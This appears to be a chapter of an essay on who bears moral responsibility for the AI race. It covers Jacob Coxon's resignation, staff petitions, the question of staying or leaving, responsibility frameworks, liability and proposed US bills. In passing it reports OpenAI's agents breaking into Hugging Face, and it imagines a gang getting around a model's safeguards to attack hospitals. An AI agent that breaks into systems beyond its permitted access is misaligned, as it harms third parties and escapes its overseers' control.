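### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of helping to train models there and at OpenAI. According to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote on X that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety.

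Coxon told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). Most agreed that the risks were serious but accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. In his post, he asked other researchers whether "it's happening anyway" was a good enough reason to do that (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

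Anthropic could probably replace Coxon's research, since he had been there only four months. But a replacement couldn't have given his warning, which had more than 150 million views within two days. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, so Coxon's warning was unusual for the size of its audience. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had also resigned with a warning that the world was "in peril", but Landymore found his letter painfully short of specifics.

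It is hard to say what the resignation changed. Amodei called for a slower pace four days later, but Pachocki of OpenAI had done so two days before Coxon left. Employees may also be able to warn the public without resigning. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly backed much of what Coxon said and kept their jobs. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

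Leaving probably made Coxon more believable. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating its technology (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. That is a weaker charge than the one in his post, which said that neither company was "acting responsibly".

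Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. Coxon gave at least part of an answer when he told TIME that the leading companies should agree not to use their most powerful internal models to speed up the development of the next ones. Asked whether he regretted his own work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. By Kutz's standard, Coxon stopped participating in the race when he resigned but is still accountable for his earlier part in it.

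### The petition

A person who refuses to build something can be replaced, but "someone else would do it" is a weaker excuse if the likely replacements refuse too. Earlier in 2026, almost a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A company that refuses achieves little if a competitor agrees, so it made sense for employees of competing companies to sign together.

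"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, drew signatures from even more companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of that day's signatures, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon signed, and so did Drago, who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

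It would have made no difference if any one of them had not signed. Nefsky has since argued that people can help without making a difference. Roughly, an act helps if, at the time, the goal might still fail partly because too few people act that way. The signatures could help in this way by showing staff how many of their rivals agreed with them, which is the kind of thing players in an assurance game need to know. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people in every lab, and in China and the United States, see that the others also think they need to slow down.

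The petition does not ask any company to slow down now, or its signatories to do anything more. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026) that many signatories didn't want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the wording too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi replies that blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures, and Soares and thezvi are probably both right.

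Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, and US congressman Josh Gottheimer announced his support (2026) a week later. But the signatories were only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based on a count of LinkedIn profiles. They also included Amodei and Pachocki, who don't need a petition to influence their own companies. An ordinary engineer can fairly say that only a common rule would work, but a chief executive who says so still has to explain what the company is doing in the meantime.

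### Does taking part raise standards?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a more cautious company. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff believe that no rival would act as responsibly, and that their company therefore has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended his decision to join Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would like. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation with unusual credibility, and he thought these benefits outweighed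 Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race.

Carlsmith noticed a weakness in his own reasoning: picturing today's industry with Anthropic removed can make its absence look worse than it would have been, because its staff would have gone somewhere else. Some might have made other companies more careful, or worked for governments. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing even if that crippled its business.

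Adding a careful company to a race can also make disaster more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when disaster is no worse than losing, skill counts for little, and teams know nothing about one another's strength. The model assumes that every team has the same attitudes, so a new team that persuaded the others to be careful could lower the risk instead. Anthropic would therefore need to show that it has changed its rivals' behavior, not just that its own is better.

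Its rivals can make the same argument. Marks says AI companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Each company may sincerely believe its competitors are less responsible, but they can't all be right. Coxon thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

Employees' shares are another reason for doubt. In reply to Carlsmith's essay, one Anthropic employee said the value of the shares hardly affected their judgment, and another reader answered that people often don't notice what influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being, partly so he could give money away, and said he might give them up later.

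### Workers outside the laboratories

Sterri and Skjelbred, philosophers at the University of Oslo, suggest in *Automation and Its Discontents* that pressure to stop AI could come from workers in general. They want a long-lasting international ban on research into very powerful AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban, but Sterri and Skjelbred object that serious accidents may not come in time and that companies could dismiss small ones as glitches. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Labour movements also have far more members than AI safety groups and already have links across borders.

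For this to work, people would have to lose their jobs quickly. If automation is slow, workers may blame themselves for not retraining, and governments can placate them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that people who want a ban might do best, in the short run, to let automation speed up and to oppose policies that soften its effects.

That makes them unlikely allies of Mechanize, which wants to hasten automation for the opposite reason. They admit that the plan is "ethically dubious", because it allows people to suffer for an uncertain benefit. Their defence is that businesses may normally replace workers with machines, since almost everyone gains from this in the long run. But that defence doesn't fit a plan to stop automation before those gains arrive, and the workers wouldn't have agreed to serve as a warning. The plan might also need secrecy, because few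 workers would trust a campaign whose allies had helped to put them out of work. And a sudden crisis could lead to an authoritarian government instead of a ban.

More usefully, they argue that people who can't change anything alone may be able to do so through existing organisations. A union can press for limits on AI without wishing for unemployment first. Union members and AI researchers would both need to act while employers still depend on them.

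### Staying or leaving

The case for staying is strongest for someone like Hubinger, who works on safety, can speak in public and may be able to persuade the people in charge. If all such people left, the company would keep building with fewer staff who would notice a problem or object to it. Carlsmith argues that a person can do good even inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also responds to the suggestion that everyone should act as they would want all the racers to act. He says some racers intend to charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't match a careful person's restraint.

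He decided in advance that losing the freedom to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. He also hoped that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would admit it and go. Someone who can't name anything that would make them resign is probably not basing their decision to stay on a judgment about the consequences.

The case for leaving is strongest for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. Such a person directly speeds up the danger, may be hard for the field as a whole to replace, and often has little say over what the company does with the results. Friends, pay and status also make it harder to see the situation clearly from inside. If Kutz is right, there is also a reason to leave that doesn't depend on the consequences, since nobody should take part in gambling with other people's lives without those people's consent.

 

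A safety researcher with real influence has a good reason to stay in the job, but a capabilities researcher who stays only because someone else would do the work has a poor one.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise build it. Anyone who sincerely offers that justification should want the others to stop, and should be willing to stop with them. If a company says its rivals leave it no choice but opposes a rule that would bind them all, it has other reasons for building.

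## How responsibility divides among companies, governments and the public

A rule that binds every AI company needs legislators to pass it, officials to enforce it, and voters who care whether they do. All these people could help prevent a dystopia, so it matters how much responsibility each of them has. Philosophers have long argued about who should deal with climate change, and Persson and Hedlund apply five principles from that debate to AI.

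### Five principles

Under the principle of effectiveness, each task goes to whoever will do it best. Frontier companies are best placed to protect their models from theft and test them before release. Only governments can force an unwilling company to comply. Large investors can vote on board members. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription achieves almost nothing alone, so users have few duties, and voters have slightly more because they choose the legislators. Persson and Hedlund add that even a division of duties that looks efficient will fail in practice if the people who bear them think it grossly unfair.

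Dividing responsibility by **ability** gives similar results, since frontier companies and rich governments have the most money, knowledge and control. Persson and Hedlund think that anyone who can help steer AI well should do so, unless it would require too great a sacrifice. Investors who know the industry could press a company to be careful, and users and voters could at least learn what they are buying or voting for.

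**Desert** usually depends on what people have already done. For example, the countries that emitted the most carbon may owe the most towards repairing the damage. Persson and Hedlund adapt the principle to AI by asking who is now creating risks or possible benefits. Frontier companies come first again, followed by the investors who fund them and the governments that buy risky systems. An ordinary user funds a tiny part of the risk, and a voter who has never used AI may have created none.

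Equality could mean dividing the work so that AI's risks and benefits are spread more evenly. Companies and governments would then do most of the work, but they would have to share the gains and listen to a wider range of users and voters. Equality could also mean that everyone does the same amount of work, but a shop assistant can't do as much about AI as a government minister.

Persson and Hedlund use **need** to mean vulnerability to AI's effects. In climate policy, poor countries often carry less of the burden because they already have enough problems. By the same reasoning, a clerk who may soon lose a job to AI should bear less responsibility than an investor who will profit from it. Persson and Hedlund are wary of this reasoning because others could use the clerk's reduced responsibility as an excuse to ignore the clerk.

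Companies and rich governments bear most of the responsibility if it is divided by effectiveness, ability or desert, while the principles of equality and need support a larger role for people who now have little say.

### Responsibility and influence

If whoever assigns a duty must also give people the influence they need to fulfil it, then telling people they share responsibility for AI requires letting them affect it. Buddeberg describes workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI systems, often on very short contracts and for pay at or below subsistence level. They can't vote in American elections, and their own governments have little control over frontier AI companies. It would be unfair to tell these workers that they are responsible for the future of AI without giving them more influence over it.

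Persson and Hedlund conclude that if people without influence ought to have more responsibility, everyone who can should help them become able to carry it. A rich government could pay for technical staff in poorer countries and invite those countries to negotiations. A company could let its data workers form unions. Until they get such help, people without influence have at most a duty to ask for it, and only where asking is safe.

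Persson and Hedlund warn against concluding that AI companies should have even more influence if they have the most responsibility. A duty requires only the influence needed to fulfil it. For example, a company that must keep its models secure needs control over its own computers and staff, but not the power to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that many injustices come from people following normal rules. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) discusses clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, many of them at the end of long chains of importers and contractors. A factory owner at the bottom of the chain might say that raising wages would bankrupt the business, and the shopper who bought the clothes had probably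 never heard of the factory.

On Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. They can fulfil the duty only by acting together. Young didn't want to abolish blame, and thought that a manager who has workers beaten is plainly guilty. She offered four considerations to help people decide how much they should do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* summarises:

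- **Power:** how much they can influence the system.
- **Privilege:** how easily they could afford to change what they do.
- **Interest:** how much they would gain from reform, which gives even victims some responsibility.
- **Collective ability:** whether they already belong to a group that can act, such as a union, a church or a shareholders' association.

Young's model fits AI best where institutions gradually stop needing people, because that could happen without anyone breaking a rule. It fits the race between frontier companies less well, because a few identifiable executives make the most important decisions. Consumers also have less power than the shoppers Young describes. As Buddeberg points out, AI is now almost impossible to avoid, and few users know how much poorly paid work went into it.

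In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) agrees with critics that the four considerations are vague and can conflict. Countries that export oil have the power to slow climate change but a financial interest in not doing so. Investors in frontier AI are in a similar position if caution reduces their profits. This conflict doesn't cancel their duty, but it is a reason to expect them to neglect it unless others pressure them.

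### Too many people to question

Where others fear a responsibility gap, Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that the real trouble is having too many responsible people.

Kiener's argument starts with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer. He should acknowledge his part in the death, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". On his account, a person is answerable in this way if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

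If a self-driving lorry killed someone, programmers, testers, regulators, interface designers, executives and others could each be fully answerable for the death, however many people were involved. Like Fischer and Ravizza, Kiener ignores alternative causes that played no part in the outcome, so an AI company can't avoid answering for its model by pointing to a rival that would have released a similar one.

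Nobody has time to question hundreds of people, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. One solution is for somebody to volunteer, giving others permission to hold them to account.

Kiener may be exaggerating the dilemma. He says it can be appropriate to go first to those with more responsibility. It is not arbitrary to question the chief executive who approved a release before the person who designed its menus.

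### One release, three answers

Suppose a company releases a frontier model after testing it thoroughly. A criminal gang finds a way around its safeguards and uses thousands of copies to shut down hospital computers in a dozen countries. The gang is guilty, but others also have a duty to prevent a repeat or to explain their part.

| | Five principles | Young's model | Strict answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
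| **The company** | The most: it created the risk and can reduce it | Much power, so a large share of the reform | Must explain its tests and safeguards |
| **Governments** | A lot: only they can bind every company | Power to change the rules | Officials who approved the model must explain why |
| **Investors** | Some: they funded the risk | Privilege, and votes they can combine | Only if they had a duty to guard against misuse |
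| **Ordinary users** | Little | Some privilege, but little power alone | Probably nothing to answer for |
| **Voters** | Little each, more together | A share, through parties and campaigns | Probably nothing to answer for |
| **Patients abroad** | Little, but a claim to more say | A strong interest in reform | Others owe them an answer |

The company comes first on all three approaches, but for different reasons. Kiener would expect it to answer to the patients even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, perhaps by publishing its test results and explaining how the gang got past its safeguards. Any investigation could then show whether somebody was careless, and Kiener allows for blame at that point.

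A company's duties before a release also depend on whether it can undo the release. Amodei proposed in June, according to Axios, that unsafe releases be reversed as well as blocked. But nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a company needs to be surer that a model is safe before releasing it for download.

### Who pays

Tort law, which lets people sue over harm, already covers AI. It requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, as the legal site Lawfare explains. In November Amodei said that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he added that obeying AI laws should not by itself protect companies from being sued.

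How much victims recover depends on how courts divide liability. Suppose the hospitals lose $10 billion and the gang disappears. A court finds the gang 60% at fault, the AI company 30% and a careless software supplier 10%. If each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the hospitals get $4 billion. Under "joint and several" liability, they could collect the whole $10 billion from the AI company, which would then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. That is hard on the company, but without this rule the hospitals bear most of a loss they may have done nothing to cause.

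In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald defend holding several people liable for a harm even if no single person made the difference. They imagine ten people pushing a boulder down a hill onto a car when any five could have done it. No one person's push was necessary, but all ten can still owe the owner for the car.

Hyperdimensional's *where we are headed part ii* expresses concern about making AI developers liable for too much. It imagines a world of dim-witted people where somebody discovers and sells spring water that gives them human intelligence, and argues that the seller shouldn't be liable for everything people ever do with that intelligence. That is right, but a rule based on fault would make the seller liable only for carelessness, such as supplying a customer who had announced a plan to poison the town.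 Hyperdimensional grants that courts might eventually settle on a sensible standard of care, but is less confident about how such lawsuits work in practice.

A more serious weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. A precaution that costs $30 billion and removes the risk would be worth it for the public but not for the owners. Amodei and thezvi therefore want regulation as well as liability.

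### Who decides

Congress has three proposals for letting the government block dangerous models, and each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ in how much they would require of companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the officials who approved a model would share responsibility if it caused a disaster. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability rule seems to fit OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face better than a gang misusing a model on purpose. Most of the draft's measures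 would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. A company could, for example, let an AI system take the blame and lose nothing itself. The Pope also said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice are missing.

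On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Most African countries take part in the G20 only through the African Union, so many of the people with the least influence over AI would still have very little.

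Requiring human control of AI is not enough to prevent a dystopia, because a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI army would meet that requirement. An agreement on human control would need to specify who may control the most powerful systems and who can remove the people in control.

### What the public wants

Americans have told pollsters for years that they want rules for AI. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. In an earlier YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harm their technology causes.

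The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. All these polls came before the accidents of 2026. They indicate what people prefer when asked, but not how much they care.

Elections are a harder way for the public to influence AI, because a voter has to weigh it against every other issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. But AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. The industry's campaign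 groups did poorly, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

According to Transformer, strong AI laws have become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign them, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. Voters therefore have influence, but it is slow and indirect, and they may use it to get cheaper electricity instead of limits on frontier training.

### Everyone, or a few?

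Spreading responsibility widely may protect the few people who make the decisions. Beck explains that Arendt thought talk of collective guilt in post-war Germany hid what particular people had done. An AI executive could likewise hide their own role in a disaster by saying that society as a whole had failed to prepare.

Young answers that sharing a duty to reform a system doesn't clear anyone of a specific wrong. That works only if people keep asking about specific wrongs, but Young also thought that blame often makes people defensive and hinders reform. Beck objects that she separates blame from political responsibility too sharply, because people with the power to help reform an unjust system can be to blame if they refuse. By this reasoning, an executive who lobbies against safety rules can be to blame for doing so.

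The opposite worry is that blaming a few executives excuses everyone else. Customers pay for AI, investors profit from it, and voters elect the politicians who permit it. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes the related argument that Young's model plays down the guilt of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war.

But blaming one person doesn't logically excuse another, as the example of the ten people pushing the boulder shows, and it may not make others feel excused in practice. Barry and Macdonald point out that campaigners who blamed Nike for sweatshops also found it easier to mobilise ordinary shoppers, because people could see how their own shoes connected them to the factories. Campaigns in other industries may work differently, but this one suggests that naming those who make the decisions can make the public feel more responsible.

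How much blame customers, investors and voters deserve depends on what they knew and could have done. A nurse who uses a chatbot because the hospital requires it has done nothing wrong. A fund manager who holds a large stake in an AI company, knows the danger and votes against outside safety checks shares the blame with the directors. Voters are harder to judge because each vote covers dozens of issues, but those who knowingly choose a candidate for promising to remove safeguards bear some of the blame when companies take advantage.
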